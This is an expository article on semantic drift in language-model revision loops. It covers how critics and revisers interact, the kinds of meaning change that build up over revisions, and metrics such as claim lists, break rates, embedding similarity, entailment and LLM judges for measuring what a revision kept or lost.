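# How meaning drifts when language models revise their own outputs to satisfy a critic

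## How a revision loop works and how meaning can change in it

In a revision loop, a language model writes a draft, a critic points out problems, and a model rewrites the draft to address them. The cycle then repeats with the new draft. People use such loops to polish abstracts, repair code, check citations in reports and make chatbot answers less harmful. The loop normally ends when the critic has no more objections. The text then meets the critic's criteria, but it may no longer mean what the first draft meant or what the user intended. Semantic drift is change in a text's meaning, beyond what the critic asked for, that builds up over one or more rounds of revision.

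### The parts of the loop

Nowicki and Bhat (2026) built a typical loop in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for developers who use Anthropic's models. One model writes a research brief with citations. A separate grader fetches every web address in the brief and checks every quotation against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The grader sends its objections to the writer, which revises the brief until it passes. Here the grader is the critic, and the writer is also the reviser, the model that rewrites the draft. A round is one critique followed by one rewrite. A pass is the critic's verdict that the current draft meets the criteria. Anyone looking for drift compares later versions with the original, which is normally the first draft or the user's instructions.

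Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, wrote the procedure out formally. Let $x$ be the task and $y_t$ the draft after $t$ rounds. Then

$$(J_t, v_t) = V(x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_t, v_t, h_t)$$

Given the task and the current draft, the critic $V$ returns a verdict $J_t$ (1 for a pass, 0 otherwise) and a report $v_t$ of the remaining faults. The reviser $\pi$ produces the next draft from the task, the current draft, the report and the history $h_t$, which consists of the earlier drafts and feedback still in its context.

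A loop also needs a stopping rule. Jiang and colleagues stopped when a draft passed or after eight revisions. The cap matters because loops get stuck. When the task was to hit an exact word count, 84.8% of the failed runs produced a draft identical, byte for byte, to an earlier one. A loop can therefore end without the text passing, and Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for its commercial version of the loop, has separate labels for a result that satisfied the rubric and one that ran out of iterations. A loop can also stop when the text settles, which requires no critic. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, counted a text as settled once two rewrites in a row each had an edit distance below 2% and changed the word count by less than 3%.

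*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) sorts critics into four kinds: people, tools, another model, and the model that wrote the draft. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) divides outside sources of feedback into trained critic models, external knowledge such as retrieved documents, and tools such as compilers. Success with one kind of critic is little evidence of success with another. For example, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a model that improves its answer with outside feedback has not shown that it can find its own mistakes.

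Models can improve their answers far more when feedback names what is wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems and graded the answers against checklists of about ten items each. When the models had to work out for themselves what to improve, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the feedback named the failed items, most of the larger models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested newer models with exact feedback from a rule-based critic. They reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 met all the constraints in 99.8% and 99.0% of cases, while the small Qwen3 1.7B did so in 17.4%. The constraints were ones a program can check, like word counts and forbidden words. These success rates don't measure what else the models changed while revising.

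### Where the loop came from

Two early papers gave the loop its present form, though their results are now only of historical interest. In one of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023), a single model writes, criticises and revises, using three prompts and no additional training. The loop ran for at most four rounds, ending at a set round or when the feedback contained a stop signal. Across seven tasks, including dialogue, code optimisation and mathematics, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did about 20 percentage points better on average with the loop than when they wrote in one step. The gain on mathematics was close to zero.

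The 20-point gain averages scores that measure quite different things. Some tasks had their own metric. For the open-ended ones, people chose between the two outputs without knowing which was which, and GPT-4 was used as a substitute for human judges. A preference for the revised output does not show that it kept the content of the first. *Self-Refine* notes that one aspect of a text can improve while another declines. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) later retested the method on DeepSeek-V3 and found gains of about 3 to 20 points on four benchmarks and losses of under one point on two others.

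A few months before Self-Refine, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had used critique and revision to make training data for Anthropic's models. They gave a 52-billion-parameter model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer under one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and then rewrote it. The rewritten answer took the place of the old one in the conversation, and the process ran four times per prompt. (Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell.)

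### Drift and requested change

An example that Bai and colleagues printed in full shows the difference between drift and a requested change, which is a change of content that the critic asked for. The model was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it offered tips. The critic objected to the practical advice on committing a crime. In its first revision, the model dropped the tips, advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programs. Almost nothing of the first answer survived, but this is not drift, because the critic had asked for the removal.

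The same goes for errors of fact. If a critic rightly says that a claim is false and the reviser removes it, the loop has succeeded, but anyone who only counts missing sentences will record the removal as a loss.

In round two of the grocery example, the critique was that the answer was "perfect", but the model still rewrote it, adding a few words about covering the cost of groceries. In round three, the critique was that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. In round four, the critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and the model removed it. That change was requested, though questionable. But the same rewrite also softened a statement that theft "would cause harm" to one that stealing "can hurt" people. The critique had not mentioned that point, so the change is a very small case of drift.

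A bad request can do as much damage as drift. When a revision loses a true and important statement, the reader is worse off whether the critic demanded its removal or the reviser dropped it through drift. The distinction still matters because a bad request calls for a better critic, while drift calls for a more careful reviser or a loop that limits drift.

The boundary between a requested change and drift is easier to see in code. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tested twelve models on 200 code-editing tasks in which the only correct action was to delete something. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks correctly (79.0%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (74.0%). Most models failed mainly by leaving some of the target code in place. When GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 failed, they usually removed the target but also deleted too much or edited code outside the task, which is drift.

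Other writers use the term "semantic drift" differently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies it to grading criteria whose effective meaning shifts during training even though their wording stays the same. *SAHOO* (2026) comes closer to the sense used here, but defines drift as a distance between the first response and the current one. It converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and computes $(1 - s)/2$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If a rewrite corrects a false claim at the critic's request, this measure counts the correction as drift.

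### Kinds of change in meaning

An invented medical summary includes this sentence: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points in patients under 60, but three fainted, and we advise against prescribing it yet." A reviser can change the sentence's meaning in at least six ways.

| Kind of change | What happens | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A claim disappears | The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points in patients under 60, and we advise against prescribing it yet. |
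| Corruption | A claim is present but wrong | The drug lowered blood pressure by 18 points in patients under 60, but three fainted, and we advise against prescribing it yet. |
| Addition | A new claim appears | The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points and prevented strokes in patients under 60, but three fainted, and we advise against prescribing it yet. |
| Strengthening | A hedge or condition disappears | The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points, but three patients fainted, and we advise against prescribing it yet. |
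| Weakening | A claim becomes less definite | The drug may have lowered blood pressure somewhat in patients under 60, but three fainted, and we advise against prescribing it yet. |
| Change of stance | The author's position shifts | The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points in patients under 60, but three fainted, so doctors should prescribe it with care. |

The categories overlap. A model often strengthens a claim by deleting a few words, but strengthening is distinct because the claim remains in a bolder form. A critic checking for concise prose could easily approve the fourth version as an improvement.

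Deletion and corruption are the two kinds of change that researchers have separated on a large scale. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models carry out long series of edits on real documents, with no critic. Every edit came with an instruction to undo it, so a perfect model would have restored the original document. The team counted elements, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after each pair of edits. They attributed any drop in the count to deletion and the rest of the damage to corruption. Most of the damage came from deletion in weaker models and from corruption in the frontier models of the time, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Corruption is easy to miss when skimming, because a recipe that lists 800 grams of butter instead of 200 still looks complete.

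### Why a loop might let content drift

Three features of the usual design could let these changes through. All three are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The critic usually checks the draft against its own criteria and is not told to compare it with the original. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, the critic receives $x$ and $y_t$, and the formula does not include the first draft $y_0$. The critic in *Self-Refine* likewise receives the task and the latest draft. In Jiang and colleagues' word-count tasks, a draft passed if it had the right length and contained a fixed set of required words or phrases, whatever the rest of it said. Commercial loops have the same structure. The grader in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* judges the output against the user's rubric in a separate context, and the one that Nowicki and Bhat describe is stateless, meaning it carries nothing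 over from one evaluation to the next. Such a grader cannot detect that a paragraph from the first draft is missing from the third unless the rubric requires that paragraph. A critic that is itself a language model may also give rising scores to a text that is not improving. If meaning is lost because the critic does not compare drafts with the original, the losses should shrink when it also receives the original and has to check against it.

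Another possible cause is that each round starts from the latest draft. Once a condition has dropped out, a reviser that sees only the current version has nothing to restore it from. Some support for this comes from AI agents that keep notes for their own later use. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), four models managed their own notes, and each model's task accuracy rose and then declined as it kept rewriting them. The paper attributes the decline to the repeated rewriting itself.

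However, small changes need not add up if they point in random directions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports an example from the training of image generators. Replacing half of the valid critiques with critiques of other images did only modest harm, because the unrelated errors cancelled out. But a consistent bias in the critic's rewrites accumulated. When the critic was biased towards sunsets, 95.4% of the images contained sunsets even with the bias at half strength. By analogy, a reviser that always chooses confident sentences would be more dangerous than one that makes occasional random errors.

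One experiment suggests that drift need not grow with every round. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 research abstracts ten times each, showing it only the title and the latest version and telling it to preserve every claim and number. With output randomness set to zero, the abstracts stopped changing after 2.6 rewrites on average, and a Gemini model that judged ten of them found the meaning intact in all ten. Ten is a small sample, though, and a text can stop changing after losing something in the first rewrite. Many loops also give the reviser more than the latest draft; *Self-Refine* supplied all the earlier drafts and feedback. This history affects the edits. When Jiang and colleagues removed it from stuck runs of two small models, the share that broke out of repetition on the next step rose by 42 and 49 percentage points, although final success rose by only 11 and 5. They did not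 measure how this affected meaning.

Finally, the reviser often regenerates the whole text to fix one part of it, which can introduce errors into sentences that nobody criticised. Laban and colleagues tested whether local editing would help by giving four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The documents came out slightly worse. GPT 5.4, for example, finished with a fidelity score of 68.3 out of 100 with tools and 71.5 without. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the models with tools still wrote out the text of many files themselves, and many of the tasks, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and merging it again, required restructuring the whole document. Local editing may still help with smaller changes, such as when a critic objects to one sentence.

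## Measuring what a revision kept, altered and lost

Someone who reads only the final draft cannot tell what is missing from it. They need to check each later version against a claim list, which breaks the original into separate checkable statements with their numbers, conditions and hedges. Two rates summarize the comparison. The incorporation rate is the share of the critic's requests that the revision fulfils. The break rate is the share of previously satisfactory content that is worse or missing after the revision. Software can do part of the checking, but each automatic measure misses some kinds of change.

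### Making the claim list

Each entry in the list should be a statement that someone could mark right or wrong without reading the rest of the text. It should include any conditions and hedges. If the original says that a drug may help patients under 60, but the list says only that it helps patients, nobody using the list will notice when a later draft drops the "may".

People also lose hedges when they restate a text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. It is therefore safer to make the list of claims from the original than from a summary. It is also safer to make it before the loop starts, because someone who has already read the revision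 may overlook the claims it left out.

A language model can write the first version of the list of claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated its source, three were missing from the lists, and 13 did not make sense on their own. The responses were factual answers, such as biographies, and an argument full of hedges may be harder to split into claims. People also sometimes disagree about what a good split is. When three annotators rated split sentences on five criteria for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion.

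*DecMetrics* (2025) tests automatically for gaps in the list of claims. It joins the claims back together and uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to check whether the result covers the original.

Claim lists get long. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a model split 4,903 summary sentences into 23,121 claims, or nearly five per sentence. At that rate, a report of 100 sentences would produce almost 500 entries, and many of them would hardly matter. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) therefore counts only important facts as losses:

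$$\text{Loss} = (F_{src} \cap F_{imp}) \setminus F_{gen}$$

Here $F_{src}$ is the set of facts in the source, $F_{imp}$ the set of important facts and $F_{gen}$ the set of facts in the new text. Which facts are important depends on the reader, and models are unreliable at grading importance without a written rubric. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same clinical details without one, the models' agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although that test used a different pair of models and different items. Whoever lists the important facts should write down the criteria for importance as they do so.

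### The two rates

The next step is to score every claim in every version. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the score of claim $i$ after $t$ rounds: 1 if the text states it fully and correctly, 0.5 if it does so partly, and 0 if the claim is absent or wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) defined both rates on scores like these in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. They used rubrics written by experts, but the formulas work equally well on a claim list.

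If $T_t$ is the set of claims that the critic asked the reviser to fix in round $t$, the incorporation rate is

$$\text{Inc}_t = \frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i \in T_t} \mathbb{1}[s_{i,t} = 1]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a half-fulfilled request counts as a failure. The break rate is

$$\text{Brk}_t = \frac{|\{i : s_{i,t-1} > 0 \text{ and } s_{i,t} < s_{i,t-1}\}|}{|\{i : s_{i,t-1} > 0\}|}$$

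The measure is the share of claims that got worse, out of those that were at least partly right before the revision. For a claim that the critic flagged, the correct version is the one the critic asked for, so that a requested change doesn't count as damage.

Take this invented paragraph from a report on a traffic trial:

> In March 2025, Harwick council closed Mill Street to cars. Buses and ambulances can still use it. Over the next six months, nitrogen dioxide outside the primary school fell by 18%, although two weeks of readings are missing. The closure probably caused most of the drop. Traffic on Dock Road rose by 9%, and bus journeys became four minutes faster. Of the 40 shops on the street, 11 reported lower sales and two closed. In a survey, 61% of residents supported the closure. The trial cost £120,000. The council should not make the closure permanent this year.

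The critic has the council's records and flags two errors: traffic on Dock Road rose by 19%, and the trial cost £150,000. The reviser corrects both figures but also deletes "although two weeks of readings are missing" and "probably". The rest of the paragraph stays the same.

| | Claim in the original | Score before | Score after | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council closed Mill Street to cars in March 2025 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
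| 2 | Buses and ambulances can still use it | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| 3 | Nitrogen dioxide outside the school fell by 18% over six months | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| 4 | Two weeks of readings are missing | 1 | 0 | Lost |
| 5 | The closure *probably* caused most of the drop | 1 | 0.5 | Hedge lost |
| 6 | Traffic on Dock Road rose by 9% | 0 | 1 | Corrected to 19% on request |
| 7 | Bus journeys became four minutes faster | 1 | 1 | Kept |
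| 8 | Of 40 shops, 11 reported lower sales | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| 9 | Two shops closed | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| 10 | In a survey, 61% of residents supported the closure | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| 11 | The trial cost £120,000 | 0 | 1 | Corrected to £150,000 on request |
| 12 | The council should not make the closure permanent this year | 1 | 1 | Kept |

The reviser fulfilled both requests, so the incorporation rate is 2/2, or 100%. Ten claims were right before the revision and two of them got worse, so the break rate is 2/10, or 20%. A critic that checks only for the two errors it flagged would pass this draft, but the reader no longer learns that the data have a gap or that the cause of the drop is uncertain.

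A single overall score would hide the losses. The average score across the 12 claims rises from 0.83 to 0.88 because two corrections outweigh one and a half losses. The break rate gives every claim the same weight, so omitting the trial's cost would count as much as reversing the recommendation. Neither rate counts claims that the reviser invented. To find those, someone has to list the revision's claims and check each one against the original.

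### Why the original has to stay the reference

Chen and colleagues define the break rate by comparing each version with the one just before it. This is useful for judging a single revision, but it can make a long loop look safer than it is.

Suppose that in round two the critic asks for a short explanation of nitrogen dioxide, and the reviser adds one but drops the claim that two shops closed. Of the 11 claims that had a score above zero after round one, one has now got worse, so the break rate falls from 20% to 1/11, or 9%. This rate leaves out the missing readings, because a claim that has already gone cannot break again. But three of the ten original claims that the critic never questioned, or 30%, are now damaged or missing.

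The figure that shows the total damage is a break rate measured from the start:

$$\text{Brk}_{0 \to t} = \frac{|\{i \in U_t : s_{i,t} < s_{i,0}\}|}{|U_t|}$$

where $U_t$ is the set of claims that were right in the original and that the critic has not asked to change in any round so far. Laban and colleagues followed the same principle in DELEGATE-52, their benchmark of long editing sequences: they always scored the current document against the starting document.

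Comparing each draft only with the one before it makes gradual changes hard to spot. A reviser could change "might have caused" to "probably caused" in one round and to "caused" in the next. Each step may seem acceptable to someone who sees only the two latest drafts.

Comparison with the original does not catch a revision that restores an old error. If round three changed the Dock Road figure from 19% back to 9%, the draft would match the original more closely and be wrong again. Every correction the user accepts should therefore go into the claim list as the new version of that claim.

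### Edit distance and other literal checks

Scoring hundreds of claims in every round takes time, so people often use automatic measures instead. The simplest is normalised edit distance: the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. (Some versions count characters.)

The Harwick paragraph has 97 words. The first revision deletes eight and replaces two, which gives an edit distance of 10/97, or about 10%. This score does not separate the two replacements, which are the corrections, from the eight deletions, which are the damage. Deleting only the word "not" from the last sentence would have reversed the recommendation with an edit distance of about 1%. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, which allowed a distance of up to 2%, the text would still have counted as settled.

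A faithful paraphrase can have a very large edit distance, but human raters care more about changes in meaning than changes in wording. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), they generally tolerated synonyms and reordered sentences but strongly penalised subtle shifts in fact or implied intent.

More specific literal checks are easy to run and can be more informative. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) extracts the numerals and capitalised terms from an abstract and from its AI rewrite and compares the sets. The first revision of the Harwick paragraph keeps all the names and five of the seven numerals. The critic had asked for the other two to be changed. The check therefore finds both corrections but neither loss, since the original gives the "two weeks" in words. It would be more useful against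 a reviser that corrupts figures nobody had questioned.

A list of missing words would do better here. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI from Information Loss* (2025) looks for entities and words that disappear when a model simplifies a biomedical text, then asks the model to put them back. For the Harwick paragraph, such a list would include "readings", "missing" and "probably". After a heavier rewrite, it would also include many words that the reviser had replaced with good synonyms. The study judged the completeness of the restored texts by two similarity scores, assuming that a higher score meant more complete information. That assumption is risky for one of the scores, the cosine similarity of embeddings.

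### Embedding similarity

For two texts with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The score depends heavily on topic, and a text can keep its topic while reversing its message. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity although they contradict each other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared four ways of detecting invented statements, and the one based on the cosine distance between embeddings of sentence pairs caught the fewest. The paper notes that this fits the known weakness of cosine distance with negation in a longer passage.

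Embedding models also have trouble distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied with the number's format, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but only matching chance for four-digit integers. Newer embedding models may do better.

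*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem with negation to how researchers usually define similarity, which is mainly by topic and without regard to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that standard text encoders are insensitive to both negation and hedging, though extra training on contrasting examples substantially improved their results on negation tests. Losing "probably" from the Harwick paragraph would therefore be unlikely to change the score much.

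The score can also err in the opposite direction, falling when only the wording has changed. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave models programming problems, altered the problems' wording step by step, and measured how far each model's written explanation moved from its first one. More than half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more, enough to sound noticeably different, came with code that still passed the original tests.

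BERTScore, a related measure, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using embeddings that take context into account. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), models reconstructed texts from which the researchers had deleted many of the words, and four people checked whether particular facts had survived. Across 54 reconstructions, BERTScore correlated fairly well with the human results (a rank correlation of 0.78). But when the models had only a tenth of the text, about 3% of the facts were intact and the score was still near 0.84. Even poor reconstructions can score high, so a score of 0.84 out of 1 doesn't show that a text kept its facts.

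### Two-way entailment

Entailment models can show the direction of a change as well as its size. If $A$ is a sentence from the original and $B$ is its revised version, the model tests whether $A$ implies $B$ and whether $B$ implies $A$.

| $A$ implies $B$ | $B$ implies $A$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| No | Yes | Strengthened: $B$ adds a claim or drops a hedge |
| Yes | No | Weakened: $B$ drops a claim or adds a hedge |
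| No | No | Contradictory if both cannot be true; otherwise only related, or unrelated |

The models return probabilities, so the user has to choose thresholds. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) applied the method to Texas laws that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had translated into formal logic and back into English. They called two versions equivalent if the probability of entailment was at least 0.7 in both directions and the probability of contradiction was below 0.2. They called them contradictory if that second probability reached 0.6 in either direction.

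The test should give the right answers on single sentences from the Harwick paragraph. "The closure caused most of the drop" implies "the closure probably caused most of the drop", but not the other way round, so the revision is stronger. The revised sentence about nitrogen dioxide is weaker than the original, because nobody could infer from it that two weeks of readings are missing. If the reviser had deleted "not" from the recommendation, the new sentence would have contradicted the original.

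The test works badly on the paragraph as a whole. The two figures corrected at the critic's request contradict the old ones, so the whole revision would count as contradictory. Even without those figures, neither version would imply the other, because one edit strengthened the text and another weakened it. It makes more sense to test each claim separately and skip the ones the critic flagged.

Entailment models also make systematic mistakes. Amrollahi and colleagues found that an entailment model still labeled 22% of the laws that had passed a formal equivalence check as "strengthened". They attribute this to the wordier English of the back-translations, which the model misclassified as stricter rules. A reviser that lengthens the text could cause the same error.

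Entailment scores can agree only weakly with human ratings. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three such scores with human ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries written by language models. The best of the three had a correlation of only 0.30 with the human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which someone looking for invented content would most want to find. With 51 summaries the estimate is imprecise, but it gives little reason to trust an entailment score without reading the sentences it marks.

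### Question-answering checks

Another approach turns every claim in the original into a question and has a model answer it from the revision alone. If the answer changes or is missing, the revision has altered or dropped the claim. This check would find the claim lost from the revised Harwick paragraph, which no longer answers "How many weeks of readings are missing?" But it could miss a lost hedge. The answer to "Did the closure cause most of the drop?" is "yes" in the revision and "probably" in the original, which a lenient checker might treat as the same. Catching that change requires a question about how certain the claim is. Finding additions requires a second set of questions about the revision, because questions about the original only cover claims that were already there.

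*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had a model rewrite test questions in the style of different people, then had a second model judge whether the known answer still followed from the rewritten text. The researchers chose judge models that rarely approved a text with missing information, accepting that these models would also reject some good rewrites. They also ran another checker and used the cases where the two disagreed to put error bars on their results. A strict judge also suits a revision loop in which losing a claim is worse than spending time on a false alarm.

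### Language models as judges

A language model can be used to compare both versions and check whether the meaning has changed. This is easy to set up, and it may detect hedges and negations that a similarity score does not capture. It is weakest at detecting omissions.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error. A judge read the consultation transcript and scored each note, and the team measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector.

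The proposed explanation for missed omissions is that they leave no text to point at. If so, a list of claims should help by giving the judge something specific to look for. Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had models first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. A pipeline that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A single long prompt using the same procedure flagged 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both still missed most of the flawed notes, and both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

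Clinical notes are a hard case because a note compresses a long conversation and may leave things out for good reason. Two drafts of the same paragraph are easier to compare, but models can still miss what was deleted. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark that Fox and colleagues cite, models saw the original and edited documents side by side. They scored 86% to 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the subject, but their scores were 57% lower on average for deletions. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors.

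A high detection rate can also be misleading. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges could spot faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of them, the best result, but also flagged 29.6% of the chains with no faults. Tests of a judge should therefore include some revisions in which nothing has changed.

More recent judges agree with people fairly well when the task is to rate short texts. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked models to turn small sets of facts into sentences, and then compared judges with human ratings of faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. In September 2026 they reported these results for 540 texts:

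| Judge | Same rating as the human | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.6% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 66.7% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 54.8% | 80.9% |

Overall agreement can hide a bias that affects the comparison being made. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models are less faithful when given false facts. False facts lowered the score by 0.05 points when Kimi K3 was the judge and by 0.18 when DeepSeek judged the same texts. Someone comparing two revision loops could likewise mistake a judge's stylistic preference for a difference in how much content each loop kept.

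### Parsers, and how the general measures compare with them

For some kinds of document, a program can extract the content and compare it directly. Laban and colleagues wrote a parser to do this for each of the 52 document types in DELEGATE-52. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. It treats 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms as the same, and ignores the order of the ingredients. To test the parsers, the team removed parts of documents and checked that the scores fell in proportion.

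Laban and colleagues' split between deletion and corruption also relies on the parsers. If the original has $n_{ref}$ elements, the new version has $n_{gen}$ and the overall score is $s$, then

$$\text{deletion} = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_{gen}}{n_{ref}}, 1\right), \qquad \text{corruption} = \min\left(\frac{n_{gen}}{n_{ref}}, 1\right) - s$$

If a revision cuts a recipe from ten ingredients to nine and scores 0.7, the formula attributes 0.1 of the loss to deletion and 0.2 to corruption. But the formula only compares the number of ingredients, so if a reviser drops one ingredient and invents another, it records the whole loss as corruption.

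A parser misses anything its author did not plan for. A parser that extracted dates, percentages and costs from council reports would catch a wrong figure in the Harwick paragraph, but it would miss the lost "probably" unless it also recorded how certain each claim was. Parsers work much better on recipes, ledgers and configuration files than on essays.

Laban and colleagues tested the general measures against their parsers on 9,851 pairs of documents from their experiment, covering all 52 types and the full range of scores. They checked how well each measure reproduced the parser's ranking. GPT 5.4, which rated the equivalence of the two documents from 0 to 100, did best, with a rank correlation of 0.63. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, reached 0.62 and costs almost nothing to run.

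Many of those pairs were easy because one document was much shorter than the other, so any measure could detect a problem. The team therefore analyzed about 4,600 pairs of similar length separately. On these, the correlation for GPT 5.4 fell to 0.47. Squaring 0.47 gives 0.22, which is the basis for the paper's statement that general measures capture at most 25% of the variance in the parser scores. Edit distance, ROUGE-L and one of the embedding models had correlations close to 0.40. BERTScore had the lowest, 0.28, probably because it could process only the beginning of most documents.

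Edit distance and ROUGE-L tended to penalise harmless changes in wording, while embeddings and language-model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The second problem is more dangerous in a revision loop, because the revised text usually looks good.

The comparison treats the parser scores as the truth, although the parsers have gaps too. It also tested judges that gave one number to a whole multi-page document. It is good evidence against relying on a single similarity score, but it does not show how well GPT 5.4, or a newer model, would do checking one claim at a time.

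### How far people agree with each other

Human judgement is the usual standard for all these measures, but people disagree about whether a rewrite has changed the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers judged whether rewritten claims meant the same as the originals. They found the meaning unchanged in 82% of 391 judgements, but one researcher reported a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Part of the gap may reflect which claims each person saw, since no claim went to more than two people. Still, if one annotator reports changed meaning in 20% of rewrites, another could easily report 10% or 30%. Two people should independently score at least a sample of the claims to show how much of a difference between two revision loops could come from the scorers.

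The form of the question also matters, because *Averaging Bias* reports that people's faithfulness labels for a whole text do not reliably match the labels for its parts. A reader may call the revised Harwick paragraph faithful overall because eight claims survived unchanged, but would have to say no if asked whether it still mentions the missing readings.

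## What repeated rewriting does when there is no critic

When a model repeatedly rewrites a text without a critic, nobody has asked for a change of content, so every change in meaning is drift. Such experiments measure the loss from rewriting alone, which gives a baseline for revision loops. Each round is one rewrite, or one translation into another language and back. The results vary widely. Small models from 2023 and 2024 lost nearly all the facts in a passage within ten rounds when they translated it through several languages. When GPT-5.5 polished research abstracts for ten rounds, a judge found no loss of meaning.

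### Facts lost in translation and paraphrase

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English passages into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 passages each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, all 100 to 200 words long. After each round they scored the English version with FActScore, which splits it into separate facts and has a judge model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against the original. The score is the share of those facts that the original supports. A fact that disappears does not lower the score, so the scores may understate the loss.

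One chain began with a news sentence about a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back, and each version reads like a plausible news item. After two rounds the load had become a single slab, and the car was only damaged and worth "up to" £50,000. By round ten the car's £50,000 value had become a $50,000 fine given to a bus. By round 100 a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock, and there had been an explosion.

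Facts survived best when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and worst when it was Thai. The team also built more complex chains, in which each round passed through several languages and a randomly chosen model did each translation. After ten rounds, the score was 0.063 with French and Thai in every round, and 0.054 with Chinese and German added. The difference is small, especially since the longer route takes five translations per round and the shorter one three. When a third, slightly larger model joined the shorter route, the score was 0.075. In all three set-ups, the original supported fewer than one in ten of the facts in the final text.

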